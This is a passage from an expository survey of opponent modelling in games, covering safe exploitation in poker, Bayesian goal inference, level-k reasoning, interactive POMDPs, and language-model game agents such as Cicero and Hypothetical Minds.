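| PsOpti4 | 137 | −129 | 85 | 43 |
| S1399 | 118 | −11 | 112 | 58 |
| A80 | 1,048 | −148 | 293 | 46 |
| A60 | 2,170 | −142 | 582 | 78 |

The approximate equilibrium policy averaged 56 against these opponents, so the restricted responses gave up little in general play and won much more from the intended target. Johanson and colleagues also had an adaptive program choose among four restricted responses during play. It won more than the equilibrium policy did against two competition programs that had not been used to build the responses. When the program chose among four ordinary best responses instead, it did poorly against those two.

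The best value of *p* depends on how far the agent can trust its model, which may vary between situations. Johanson and Bowling's *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* lets *p* differ between information sets, so the agent can rely on the model where it has seen many of the opponent's decisions and stay close to equilibrium elsewhere.

The best response to an opponent with only small weaknesses can itself be highly exploitable. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) calculated exact best responses to several opponents in Leduc hold'em. The response to the opponent closest to equilibrium was the most exploitable, at 3.01 chips per hand. Against such an opponent, many choices are almost equally good, but a best response always picks the slightly better one. Against an opponent that deviated strongly from equilibrium, a restricted response with *p* = 0.5 captured 46%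 of the possible gain with 6% of the best response's exploitability.

### Staking only what the opponent has given away

A restricted response limits the average loss per hand, but even a small loss adds up over a long match. Safe exploitation limits the total loss. The agent tracks how much it has gained from the opponent's mistakes and risks no more than what is left of that gain. Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm had conjectured that no method could exploit an opponent without risking the value of the game, but they disproved this in 2015.

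*Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) describes how such an algorithm works. Before each hand, the agent computes a best response to its opponent model and the exploitability of that response. If the account is at least as large as the exploitability, the agent plays the response for one hand. Otherwise it plays the equilibrium. After the hand, the agent sees the opponent's cards and considers a hypothetical opponent that makes the observed choices with those cards but plays perfectly in every other way. It then adds to the account its average payoff against this hypothetical opponent, minus the value of the game.

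In Kuhn poker, player 1 makes a mistake by opening with a bet on a queen. Against an equilibrium player 2, the bet loses an average of 1/2 chip, while checking loses 1/3. Player 1 has a queen in a third of hands, so each such bet adds a third of the 1/6 difference, or 1/18, to the amount player 2 can safely risk. After two of these bets, player 2 can risk one hand of always calling with a queen, a strategy with an exploitability of 1/9. The amount rises by 2/9 if player 1 bluffs with a jack during that hand and falls by 1/9 if player 1 makes no visible mistake.

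Player 1 loses nothing by bluffing too often with jacks while player 2 plays the equilibrium, so these bluffs add nothing to the account. An agent that follows this rule will therefore never exploit a player whose only fault is bluffing too often. The rule is strict because an opponent can bluff too often without losing anything and then stop.

*Best of Both Worlds* (Müller, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) also limits the total loss, but without an opponent model. Its algorithm mixes equilibrium play with a learning algorithm that starts with very little weight. Whenever the record shows that some fixed policy would have done much better than equilibrium play, the algorithm doubles the learner's weight and restarts it. In a game with a value of zero, the expected loss never exceeds a constant, while winnings from a consistently weak opponent eventually grow in proportion to the number of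 rounds. The guarantee requires an equilibrium policy that uses every action with some probability. Otherwise, the algorithm can exploit mistakes only with the actions that the equilibrium uses.

The gains can be slow. With the settings from the proof, the learner starts a 10,000-round match of rock-paper-scissors with a weight of about 1/445. Against an opponent who always plays rock, that weight takes about 1,800 rounds to double and reaches only about 7% by the end of the match.

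An agent that has only an approximate equilibrium policy cannot guarantee the exact value of the game. Jeary and Turrini instead require it to guarantee at least the worst-case payoff of its starting policy. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) similarly requires only that adapting to an opponent not make the agent more exploitable.

### Opponents that change or feign a weakness

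An accurate model can become stale when the opponent changes strategy. After the nine jacks in the example, player 1 would have to check 13 jacks in a row before player 2's estimate fell below 1/3. That takes about 39 hands, even if player 2 sees every jack. In that time, player 2 would call about six or seven bets that player 1 makes with a king, losing one more chip each time than by folding. With a longer record, the estimate falls even more slowly. After 700 bets in 900 jacks, player 1 would have to check about 1,200 more jacks to bring it down far enough.

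One solution is to give recent hands more weight. If player 2 kept the same prior but counted only the last nine jacks, the estimate would fall below 1/3 after at most seven checks. But such a short record is noisy. Four bets in nine jacks are enough to make player 2 call with every queen, and an opponent who bluffs with exactly a third of jacks will bet at least that many about 35% of the time.

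SAGE, a language-model agent by Chen and colleagues, has a list of typical playing styles. It forms one belief about the opponent's style from all past games and another from recent ones, then takes a weighted average of the two. It also starts from an equilibrium policy. SAGE did well against opponents with simple styles, but won only 5 of 60 games of Leduc hold'em against a simpler version of itself that had the equilibrium policy and no opponent model. That version probably had few weaknesses to exploit, so SAGE risked losing more than it could gain by departing from equilibrium.

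A clever opponent can change its play deliberately to deceive the agent. Player 1 can bluff two-thirds of the time when it holds a jack, until player 2 starts calling with every queen, and then stop bluffing. Player 1 loses nothing by these bluffs while player 2 plays the equilibrium, and afterwards it gains 1/9 of a chip per hand until player 2 notices. An opponent that is learning may also change its play without intending to deceive, partly in response to what the agent does.

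An agent can detect a stale model, like any wrong one, from a run of events that the model makes improbable. Once the bluffs stop, a player 2 with a queen sees a bet in one hand out of two instead of five out of six, and loses every call instead of winning two in five. Ten lost calls in a row would have a probability of only 0.6% under the old model, but by then player 2 has lost ten more chips than it would have by folding.

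### When to return to equilibrium play

An agent that checks its predictions after every hand will eventually see an unlikely run by chance, so an ordinary significance test would raise too many false alarms. Li and Huang use confidence intervals that remain valid however often the agent checks them. Their agent tracks 30 action frequencies in Leduc hold'em and treats a frequency as a weakness only if its whole interval lies more than 10 percentage points from the equilibrium frequency. If the method's statistical assumptions hold, the chance of any false alarm against a fixed opponent is at most 5% over the whole match.

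The agent then models each weakness as the smallest deviation that fits the interval, computes restricted responses for several values of *p*, and calculates the exact exploitability of each before using it. It rejects any response whose exploitability exceeds a set limit, here 0.15 of a chip per hand. If it can no longer confirm any weakness at a scheduled check, it returns to the equilibrium.

Over 800 hands against each of 24 opponents, the agent's policies in the final fifth of the match gained an average of 0.209 chips per hand over equilibrium play. A perfect best response would have gained 1.169. Another agent used the same opponent model without a budget and played a best response to the model half the time. It gained slightly more, 0.227, but its exploitability reached 2.04. Li and Huang also tested an opponent that showed a strong weakness and then switched to the best response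 against the agent. With the budget, the agent lost 0.009 chips per hand, compared with 1.25 without it. The formal guarantee is weaker than this result suggests, because it permits an average loss of up to 0.15 on every hand, with no limit on the total.

This caution also makes the agent miss many real weaknesses. Confirming that an opponent does something 28% of the time instead of 10% takes on the order of 1,000 observations, and most situations come up only occasionally. Of 12 opponents with many small faults, the agent exploited one after 800 hands, five after 2,400 and seven after 5,000. In a larger version of Leduc hold'em, three opponents made blunders that would let a perfect best response win at least 1.30 chips per hand. The agent gained nothing from them in 800 hands, because the situation in which they blundered was too rare. The method also depends on computing exact best responses,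 which is practical only in small games.

In a two-player zero-sum game, an agent that doubts its model of the opponent can return to equilibrium play at any time and give up only the extra winnings from exploiting the opponent's mistakes. Equilibrium play doesn't offer this protection in other games, so agents have a greater need to model the other players.

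## Inferring goals and reasoning about other agents' reasoning

A house buyer usually meets a seller only once, so the buyer has no past responses to count. But the seller's behaviour may reveal a goal, such as selling quickly, which the buyer can use to predict how the seller would respond to a new offer.

### Working backwards from actions to goals

A planner looks for actions that serve a goal. In inverse planning, an observer sees the actions and infers which goal would have made them a sensible choice. Researchers who use this method to explain how people understand each other call it Bayesian theory of mind. *Satisficing Mentalizing* (2019) bases it on a principle of rationality, the assumption that agents do what best serves their goals. Without some such assumption, any action would fit any goal.

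The observer applies Bayes' rule to a list of possible goals *g*:

P(*g* | actions) ∝ P(*g*) × π(*a*<sub>1</sub> | *s*<sub>1</sub>, *g*) × π(*a*<sub>2</sub> | *s*<sub>2</sub>, *g*) × …

Here *s*<sub>1</sub> is the situation in which the agent took action *a*<sub>1</sub>, and so on. The observer doesn't need past data to estimate the policy π. It works out what an agent with each goal would do, often with the formula

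π(*a* | *s*, *g*) = exp(β*Q*(*s*, *a*, *g*)) ÷ Σ exp(β*Q*(*s*, *b*, *g*))

where *Q* is the long-run value of an action to an agent with that goal, and the sum runs over all available actions *b*. The number β describes how consistently the agent picks the better action. At β = 0 it acts at random, and at very high values it almost never makes a mistake.

Suppose the buyer considers it equally likely that the seller wants a quick sale (goal A) or cares only about the price (goal B). The seller chooses between an early and a late moving date. Under goal A the early date is worth 2 points more, and under goal B both dates are equally good. With β = 1, the seller picks the early date with probability 0.88 under A and 0.5 under B. After seeing the seller pick the early date once, the buyer raises the probability of goal A to 0.88 ÷ (0.88 + 0.5), or 0.64. Three such choices raise it to 0.88³ ÷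 (0.88³ + 0.5³), or 0.85.

In the earlier house example, offering either 80 or 100 at even odds gains the buyer 20 on average. After one early date, offering 80 gains 25.5 on average, and after three, about 34.

### When the other agent is less rational than assumed

The buyer's conclusion depends on β. A seller with β = 0.25 chooses dates more carelessly, and one who wants a quick sale picks the early date only 62% of the time. After three early dates, the probability of goal A is then only 0.66, so a buyer who assumes β = 1 and arrives at 0.85 is overconfident.

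Assuming too much rationality does more harm when the seller makes a mistake. Suppose a seller with goal A picks three early dates and then a late one. For a buyer who assumes β = 1, the late date lowers the probability of goal A from 0.85 to 0.57, and offering 80 is still the better choice. A buyer who assumes β = 5 considers such a mistake nearly impossible, so the same late date lowers the probability to below 0.001.

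An agent that plans only a few steps ahead will make the same mistake whenever the same situation comes up, so its mistakes don't average out over many actions as random slips do. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) therefore models the observed agent as a planner that does a limited search, carries out part of the plan, and then plans again. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) builds on this model, with the hypothesis that human observers also allow for mistakes in goals, plans and actions when they judge what someone is trying to do.

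An action can also fit several combinations of goal and belief. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a colleague who walks three blocks to a café although the office has a free coffee machine. An observer who sees only the walk can't tell whether the colleague loves good coffee, which is the natural inference, or just thinks the machine is broken.

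### Levels of reasoning

A seller who knows that buyers draw such inferences has a reason to pick the late date. The right conclusion for the buyer to draw from a date then depends on how many steps ahead the seller thinks.

Economists study this question with a guessing game called the beauty contest. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Level-k theory assumes that a level-0 player picks at random, which gives an average of 50. A level-1 player expects everyone else to be at level 0 and picks 33.3. A level-2 player expects everyone else to be at level 1 and picks 22.2. In general, a level-*k* player picks 50 × (2/3)<sup>*k*</sup>. In the only Nash equilibrium, everyone picks 0.

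Cognitive hierarchy theory assumes instead that a player expects a mixture of all lower levels. If *f*(*h*) is the share of players at level *h*, level *k* picks

*s*<sub>*k*</sub> = 2/3 × Σ *f*(*h*)*s*<sub>*h*</sub> ÷ Σ *f*(*h*)

with both sums running over the levels below *k*. The shares usually follow a Poisson distribution with mean τ, the average number of reasoning steps. The table uses τ = 1.5.

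| Level | Level-k guess | Cognitive hierarchy guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 23.9 |

Guesses fall more slowly under cognitive hierarchy because even a level-3 player expects some others to choose at random. *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (2026) treats the two theories as the ends of one scale of how much of the population below its own level an agent takes into account.

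*Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (2026) classifies players by their arguments because a guess is not a reliable sign of how deeply a player reasons. In its examples, a level-1 player expects the others to choose 50 to 55 and suggests about 35. A level-2 player expects some people to choose 90 and others to respond with 60, and suggests a number between 40 and 60. The level-2 player suggests a higher number because it assumes that naive players choose higher numbers.

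With only two players, the lower number always wins, so choosing 0 is never worse than any other choice. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) uses this version to identify people with high strategic ability.

### Language models in guessing games

Researchers can fit the same theories to a language model's guesses. *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) estimates τ this way. A higher τ means more steps of reasoning on average.

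*The Influence of Human-inspired Agentic Sophistication in LLM-driven Strategic Reasoners* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) compared two Claude models with 298 people in the two-player game. The students picked 34.7 on average and the experts 21.7, which correspond to about 0.9 and 2.1 levels of reasoning. Only 12% of the students and 38% of the experts chose 0, the best choice.

The team varied the models' instructions and the personal backgrounds they were told to adopt. Depending on the set-up, the smaller model, Haiku 3.5, was between 0.02 and 1.26 levels away from the human average, and the more capable Sonnet 3.7 was between 0.95 and 2.82 levels away. The stronger model was therefore a worse stand-in for people, which matters to anyone who wants to simulate human negotiators or bidders. The comparison doesn't show which model plays better, since matching people here means copying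 their mistakes. Both models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results may not hold for current ones. A language model may also simply recall the textbook answer, so Trencsenyi and colleagues added a version that disguised the game.

### Interactive POMDPs

Players in the guessing game choose only once, but in a longer interaction an agent has to revise its beliefs about the other agent while that agent's beliefs are changing too. Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi introduced the interactive POMDP for such cases in 2005. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is the standard model of a single agent that cannot see the full state of its surroundings. In the interactive version, the other agent's type is also hidden. As in Harsanyi's theory, a type includes the agent's goals and its beliefs about the first agent. But an interactive POMDP stops the nesting of beliefs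 at a fixed depth, where the innermost agent reacts to events without modelling anyone.

After each round, the agent updates its belief *b* about the state *s* and the other agent's type θ:

*b*′(*s*′, θ′) ∝ Σ *b*(*s*, θ) × P(other's action | *s*, θ) × P(*s*′ | *s*, actions) × P(θ′ | θ, actions)

The sum runs over all earlier states and types. The second factor is inverse planning, the third describes how the world changes, and the last describes how the other agent updates its beliefs based on what it has just seen.

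*(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) applies this framework to a repeated ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender proposes how to divide one unit of money, and if the receiver rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. Some of the simulated senders make random offers, and the other agents differ in how deeply they reason.

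| Depth | Agent | Model of the other | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Reactive sender | None | Starts at 0, offers more after a rejection and less after an acceptance |
| 0 | Inferring receiver | Sender is reactive or random | Rejects low offers if the sender seems reactive |
| 1 | Deceptive sender | Receiver is at depth 0 | Pretends to be random |
| 2 | Sceptical receiver | Sender is deceptive or random | Allows for the pretence |

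Suppose the deceptive sender opens with 0.1. The depth-0 receiver initially considers three types of sender equally likely: a random one, a reactive one that wants to keep at least 0.1 for itself, and a reactive one that wants to keep at least 0.5. If offers come in steps of 0.1, a random sender offers 0.1 one time in 11. At the noise level in the simulations, a reactive sender would open with 0.1 about once in 22,000 games. After seeing this offer, the receiver is 99.9% sure that the sender is random. Rejecting a random sender's offer achieves nothing, so the receiver now accepts anything above its own minimum.

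The deceptive sender carries out this calculation as part of updating its own beliefs. It assigns the new belief to each type of receiver it considers possible, then uses the receiver's response to judge how likely each type is. If the receiver accepts 0.1, its minimum must be close to 0 rather than 0.35, the other value in the simulations. The sceptical receiver has to run the sender's calculation, which includes the simpler receiver's calculation.

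This nesting makes the amount of computation grow exponentially with depth. Alon and colleagues noted in 2023 that an agent at depth *k* with |*M*| possible models of the other agent has to solve |*M*|<sup>*k*</sup> planning problems. With ten models, there are 10 problems at depth 1 and 1,000 at depth 3. Each problem in the ultimatum game is itself large, since 11 possible offers and two responses in each of 12 rounds allow about 10<sup>16</sup> different games. The deeper agents therefore plan from a sample of possible continuations. Tracking beliefs is unusually easy in this game because both players see every move, so the sender can calculate the receiver's belief exactly. If the receiver had private information, the sender would have to consider every belief the receiver might hold.

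### Learning to predict other agents

A neural network can replace much of this calculation. Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues at DeepMind introduced an early example, ToMnet, in 2018. They trained it on records of simulated agents moving around small grids. One part of the network summarized how an agent had behaved in earlier episodes, another summarized the current episode, and a third used both summaries to predict the agent's next move and the object it would go for. ToMnet learned from the training population how agents tend to act, without a built-in formula for rational behaviour. It also learned to predict that an agent that had not seen a change would keep acting on its old belief, as false-belief tests require.

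Such a network needs heavy computation only during training and then predicts quickly. Like StratFormer and the belief networks described earlier, it predicts reliably only for agents that resemble those in its training data.

Agents built from language models can state their opponent model in words. In one design that Trencsenyi and colleagues tested, the language model first writes down what it expects the opponent to guess and why, then chooses a number on that basis. In a simpler design, it chooses the number directly. Separating the two steps had no significant effect on how closely the guesses matched human ones, but the choice of language model, the background story and the wording of the instructions did have an effect.

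### How deep an agent should reason

An agent does best when it reasons one step further than the others actually do, so deeper reasoning is not always better. If the average guess in the beauty contest is 30, the target is 20, and the level-2 guess of 22.2 is closer than both the level-3 guess of 14.8 and the equilibrium guess of 0. People usually don't reason many steps ahead. *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations* (De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2022) cites one estimate of 1.5 steps on average and another of about 0.5.

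An earlier study by the same team, *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2013), measured the value of each further order of theory of mind in competitive games. Simulated agents played rock-paper-scissors, two variants with five actions, and a bidding game. A zero-order agent only learns which actions its opponent tends to repeat. A first-order agent puts itself in the opponent's place. If it has just played paper, it reasons that a zero-order opponent will expect paper again and play scissors, so it plays rock. A second-order agent expects its opponent to reason about it in this way. Each agent keeps track of which order has predicted well and can fall back on a lower one.

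First-order and second-order agents clearly beat opponents one order below them. Third-order agents won by only a small margin, and fourth-order agents had almost no advantage, so the result depended mainly on which agent learned faster. The third-order advantage stayed small in a variant with five actions, which suggests that it wasn't small just because rock-paper-scissors has three actions and deep reasoners soon run out of new predictions. In the other variant, each action loses to two others, which made opponents harder to predict, and theory of mind helped less overall. All these gains depend on opponents having predictable habits, because an agent can ensure an average result of zero in each game by playing at random.

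The 2022 experiments used a negotiation game with mixed motives. Two agents each offer to trade coloured chips with a third, the responder, who accepts the better offer or neither. All three need particular colours to cross a board to their goals. On a fixed board with fixed goals, theory of mind added at most about 2 points to an agent's score, because 1,000 rounds of practice had taught even zero-order agents which offers succeed. When the board, chips and goals changed every round, zero-order agents gained nothing from negotiating. A first-order agent competing with a zero-order agent gained 22 points, because it could work out what the responder wanted on a board it had never seen.

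Third-order reasoning still added some benefit in these negotiations, but fourth-order reasoning did not. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2014), in *Agent-based models for higher-order theory of mind*, likewise found diminishing returns above the second order among trading agents. Deeper reasoning did not always benefit the reasoner. When both competing agents on the fixed board moved from zero-order to second-order reasoning, each realized that it needed to outbid the other. Their own average gains fell slightly, from 15.0 to 14.4 points, while the responder's rose from 21.4 to 28.1.

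### Misleading a partner who reasons less deeply

Alon and colleagues (2023) showed how an agent can gain at its partner's expense by reasoning more deeply about the partner's reasoning. In their game, a buyer walks to one of two fruits and eats it. The seller sees this choice, infers which fruit the buyer prefers and sets the prices, and the buyer must then buy one of the fruits. The buyer's values for the two fruits add up to 10, as do the two distances and the two prices.

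Suppose the apple is one step away and the orange nine, and the buyer values the orange at 9.5 and the apple at 0.5. A naive buyer walks to the orange and gains 0.5. A seller who assumes that buyers always take the better option infers that the orange is worth at least 9 to this buyer and charges about 9, so the buyer gains another 0.5. A buyer who anticipates this eats the apple first and loses 0.5. The seller can infer little about the buyer's tastes from the choice of a nearby apple, so it charges about 5 for each fruit. The buyer then gains 4.5 on the orange, for a total of 4 instead of 1.

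A seller at the next depth expects this trick and ignores the choice of a nearby fruit, but it treats a walk to the distant fruit as strong evidence of a real preference. An even deeper buyer then has little room for further deception, and its policy ends up close to that of the first deceptive buyer. Alon and colleagues suggest that the benefits of depth level off in settings like this one. The deception came from maximizing reward with a model of the seller's inferences, in a game where the seller's gain was the buyer's loss. Alon and colleagues did not reward any agent for deceiving.

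### Seeing strategy where there is none

The sceptical receiver in the ultimatum game benefits from its depth of reasoning when it faces the deceptive sender, because it sees through the pretence. It can also reject low offers to make the minimum it will accept seem higher than it is, which leads some senders to offer more. The same depth is a handicap with simpler partners. The sceptical receiver took five rounds on average to recognize a truly random sender, compared with two for the receiver at depth 0, because it had to rule out that the sender was only pretending to be random.

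The sceptical receiver lost more against the reactive sender. It expects a deceiver to start with higher offers to appear random, so the reactive sender's very low opening offers don't fit its model of a deceiver. The only other type it considers is a random sender, so it concludes that the sender is random and accepts most of the offers. But a reactive sender raises its offer only after a rejection, so the receiver never sees the evidence that would correct its belief.

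Alon and colleagues propose this over-attribution of strategy as a possible mechanism for paranoia, in which people see malicious intent in harmless behaviour. The receiver's slowness to recognise random senders fits that description well, but its more damaging mistake fits less well because it leaves the receiver passive and resigned rather than suspicious. The evidence so far comes from simulated agents, not patients. The effect depends on how predictable the agents are. When Alon and colleagues made all the non-random agents much noisier, the sceptical receiver attributed random offers to a harmless sender that often made mistakes.

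### Detecting behaviour that no model explains

The depth-0 receiver cannot represent a sender that manipulates its beliefs, so it cannot detect one by Bayesian updating. Nor can it rely on the usual warning sign, a run of events it considers improbable, because a random sender is as likely to make 12 offers of 0.1 as any other particular sequence of 12 offers. In simulations, deceptive senders kept 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected.

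*ℵ-IPOMDP* (pronounced "aleph"; Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) gave the receiver two further checks. The first uses the file-compression program gzip to compare the pattern of offers with simulated patterns from each type of sender the receiver can model, because a repetitive sequence compresses much better than a typical random one. The second compares the receiver's total reward with the range it would expect from each type. Accepting 12 random offers should bring in about 6 units, whereas 12 offers of 0.1 bring in only 1.2.

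If no type passes both checks, the receiver concludes that it is facing an agent outside its model and stops relying on its predictions. In a zero-sum game, it switches to the policy with the best worst-case outcome. In the ultimatum game, it rejects every later offer, so neither side earns anything more. This deters the deceptive sender because the sender can simulate the receiver and foresee the punishment. The sender still pretends to be random, but it has to vary its offers and make them more generous. In one reported setting, this reduced the ratio of the sender's reward to the receiver's by more than 40%.

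When the protection is set strictly, the receiver also punishes senders that really are random, and so loses money it could have had by accepting. Against one type of deceptive sender, some settings cut the receiver's reward by more than half. No setting was best against every kind of sender. The checks also cannot distinguish manipulation from an ordinary error in the receiver's model, so an honest partner with unusual habits may set them off.

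Alon's 2026 summary of this work, *Theory of Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games*, names two open problems: finding the right model of the other agent, and adapting the depth of reasoning to the partner and the situation. A sceptical receiver that also considered reactive senders could recognize one and start rejecting its low offers. But considering every lower depth, as cognitive hierarchy theory does, adds more nested models to a calculation that already requires a lot of computation.

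## Building the agent from a language model

A language model can play Kuhn poker from a written description of the rules. It can also read and write messages, so it can negotiate in settings that no simulator covers. But a plain model has no fixed place to store beliefs and no set procedure for updating them, so the builder of an agent has to add these or leave the model to handle beliefs in its own way.

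The builder first decides whether to store the agent's beliefs in the context window (the text the model receives at each step), in a file of notes that lasts from one hand to the next, or as numbers in an ordinary program. The builder then decides whether the model or code calculates them. For example, when player 2 holds a queen and faces a bet, the model can estimate the chance that player 1 holds a jack, or code can calculate it by applying Bayes' rule to an estimated bluffing rate. Chen and colleagues found that a model's probability estimates for an opponent's next move in Leduc hold'em could range from 10% to 90% in the same context, which is a good reason to use code.

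The description of the opponent can be a free-form note, a set of competing hypotheses, a weight for each playing style, or a graph of what influences the opponent's decisions. The builder must also decide whether the language model, a planning algorithm or a solver picks the action, and whether to train the language model on the game.

### Cicero

Cicero, which Meta presented in 2022, gives these jobs to separate components. It plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. Each turn, the players talk privately in pairs, then give their orders simultaneously. Units often need support from another player's units, so promises matter, but they aren't binding. Everyone can see the board, but players don't know what the others have told each other or what they intend to do.

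Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, describe a cycle that Cicero repeats whenever it sends or receives a message:

1. An imitation model trained on human games predicts each player's orders from the board and the conversation.
2. A planning algorithm called piKL adjusts these predictions according to how much each player could gain from other orders.
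3. Cicero picks the orders that do best against the adjusted predictions, with a slight preference for orders that a person would give.
4. Cicero considers which orders the player it is writing to might plausibly give, and selects the ones that help Cicero most. These orders and its own form the "intent".
5. A dialogue model with 2.7 billion parameters writes messages to match the intent, and filters discard bad ones.

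In piKL, each player seeks the policy π that maximises *u*(π) − λ KL(π, τ), where *u*(π) is the policy's expected value and τ is the imitation model's prediction. The penalty works like the one in magnetic mirror descent, with human play as the magnet. If the other players' policies are fixed, the solution is

π(*a*) ∝ τ(*a*) × exp(*Q*(*a*)/λ)

where *Q*(*a*) is the value of orders *a*. Suppose a neighbour has promised to withdraw, and the imitation model predicts a 90% chance of withdrawal and a 10% chance of attack. If attacking is worth 0.1 more to the neighbour, the predicted chance of attack rises to 23% when λ is 0.1 and to 94% when λ is 0.02. Cicero has no separate lie detector for incoming messages. It simply trusts a promise less when breaking it would pay.

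Cicero learned the values of positions through self-play, and piKL also kept this training close to human play. An earlier program that learned without human data was superhuman in two-player Diplomacy but did poorly in games with several people, because it didn't behave as human allies expected. The Hanabi agents that trained only with copies of themselves had a similar problem with unfamiliar partners.

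The dialogue model learned from 12.9 million messages in about 40,000 human games. To make it follow a plan, the team had to label each message with the orders it implied. The orders players gave were unreliable labels, because players may lie or change their minds. The team therefore trained a second model on cases in which the sender seemed truthful, and used it to infer the orders from the conversation so far. Experts judged 93% of the finished model's messages consistent with its plan, compared with 83% for a version that was given the board state but no plan. A filter then removed messages that made the planned orders seem less likely. In a test, it caught 65% of the messages that contradicted the plan.

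Cicero based its messages on the orders it intended to give, so it was largely honest, although it could change its plan later. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which includes the recollections of an expert player who helped develop Cicero, also says that it generally did not lie about its plans.

In 40 anonymous online games against 82 people, Cicero averaged a score of 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. Each negotiation period lasted only five minutes, which Bakhtin and colleagues suspect helped its mistakes go unnoticed. Cicero also modeled messages only in terms of the current turn's orders, not their possible effect on a relationship later in the game.

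### Diplomacy after Cicero

Later work suggests that Cicero's success came more from its planning than from its conversation. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) confirms that Cicero wins most games but concludes that it has not mastered communication and persuasion.

In *DipLLM*, Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) had a language model choose the orders itself, in the version of Diplomacy without messages. A player can have up to 34 units with about 26 options each, so the model chooses an order for one unit at a time, taking its earlier choices into account. It won 22.3% of games in a mixed field, compared with 20.5% for Cicero's action model, when neither used search. They estimate that it needed 1.5% as much training data as Cicero, though piKL supplied the values it learned from.

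The agent needed to decide its orders one unit at a time to play well. Against six copies of an older program, an equally strong player would score 14.3%. A fine-tuned model that gave all its orders at once scored 0.8%, while the one-unit-at-a-time design scored 29.4% with fine-tuning and 9.9% without it.

Language models can also play the full game of Diplomacy, including messages, without further training. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) turns the board into text and lists the legal moves. Each model keeps a private diary and rates every other player on a scale from enemy to ally. A game played by a model with 24 billion parameters can cost about $1. The instructions greatly affect how well a model plays. When Duffy and colleagues urged one model of that size to attack more, its wins rose from 3 games in 10 to 9 in 10. Their main benchmark is weak evidence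 of how well a model would play against people, because all six opponents were copies of the same small model.

*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on the full game, at a cost of about $30,000. It analyses two training runs, only one of which improved the model's play.

### Hypotheses in words

Suspicion-Agent, from 2023, prompts GPT-4 to reason about its opponent's intentions. According to *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, the agent did better in Leduc hold'em than NFSP, the neural method based on fictitious play, but worse than CFR+, a variant of CFR.

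Hypothetical Minds adds a way to check such reasoning. The language model writes several hypotheses about the opponent's strategy, such as that it counters the agent's previous move, and uses each to predict the next move. In the version that Liu, Zhang and Wen (2026), in *Solving Repeated Games with Large Language Model*, describe, each hypothesis has a score *V* that changes after every round:

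*V* ← *V* + 0.3 × (*r* − *V*)

Here *r* is 1 if the prediction was right and −1 if it was wrong. The agent treats a hypothesis as confirmed while its score is at least 0.7. A hypothesis that starts at zero reaches this threshold after four correct predictions in a row. A single error always cancels the confirmation, because it lowers even the maximum score of 1 to 0.4.

This rule suits opponents that follow a fixed pattern, but not poker players who mix their actions. If player 1 bluffs with a jack one time in three, the best single prediction for a jack is a check. That prediction is right two times in three, so its average score is only 1/3. Bayes' rule can handle such opponents, as in the earlier example of two bluffing types.

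An agent can also predict its opponent's moves accurately but still choose a poor response. Liu and colleagues give the example of a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect in every round. Each player gets 6 points if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other player gets nothing. The opponent cooperates first, then copies the agent's previous move, and always defects in the last round. Hypothetical Minds tends to defect against this opponent, because defecting scores more in any single round. Over the ten rounds, an agent that always defects scores 28, while one that always cooperates scores 54.

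Liu and colleagues' own design, the Reflective Hypothetical Mind, reviews both its strategy and its hypotheses about the opponent after each round. It restored cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and earned the most in rock-paper-scissors. Its regret formula cannot explain the return to cooperation, because the formula holds the opponent's move fixed, so a player never regrets defecting. The improvement probably came from the language model's reasoning about earlier rounds. Plain GPT-4o, without an opponent model, earned more than the full design against three of the six opponents in the prisoner's dilemma. Each result is an average of only five runs.

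### A graph of the opponent's decisions

SOM, by Cao and colleagues, models an opponent as a graph whose arrows run from observations, through intermediate steps such as a belief, to the opponent's action. At first, every observation points directly to the action. After each move by the opponent, the language model writes an explanation of the move, extracts any intermediate steps from it and adds them to the graph. SOM keeps the steps that come up often and removes the others. To predict the next move, the language model follows the arrows and fills in one step at a time, using similar earlier predictions that turned out to be right as examples.

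Cao and colleagues tested the parts of SOM in a guessing game where the target is 80% of the average guess. They measured error as how far predictions were from the opponent's actual choices.

| Version | Error | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without a graph | 43.0% | 4% |
| With direct arrows only | 30.4% | 19% |
| With intermediate steps | 27.1% | 51% |
| Full system | 25.3% | 61% |

An opponent model built by one language model can also help another. Llama-3-8B won 7% of games against the same opponent with ordinary step-by-step prompting, and 31% with the graph and examples that GPT-4o had built.

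Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the graph's arrows are dependencies inferred from observation, not verified causes, so the graph does not show how the opponent really decides. The examples don't reliably show this either, because SOM stores the reasoning behind every correct prediction, including those that were right by luck.

### Memory between hands

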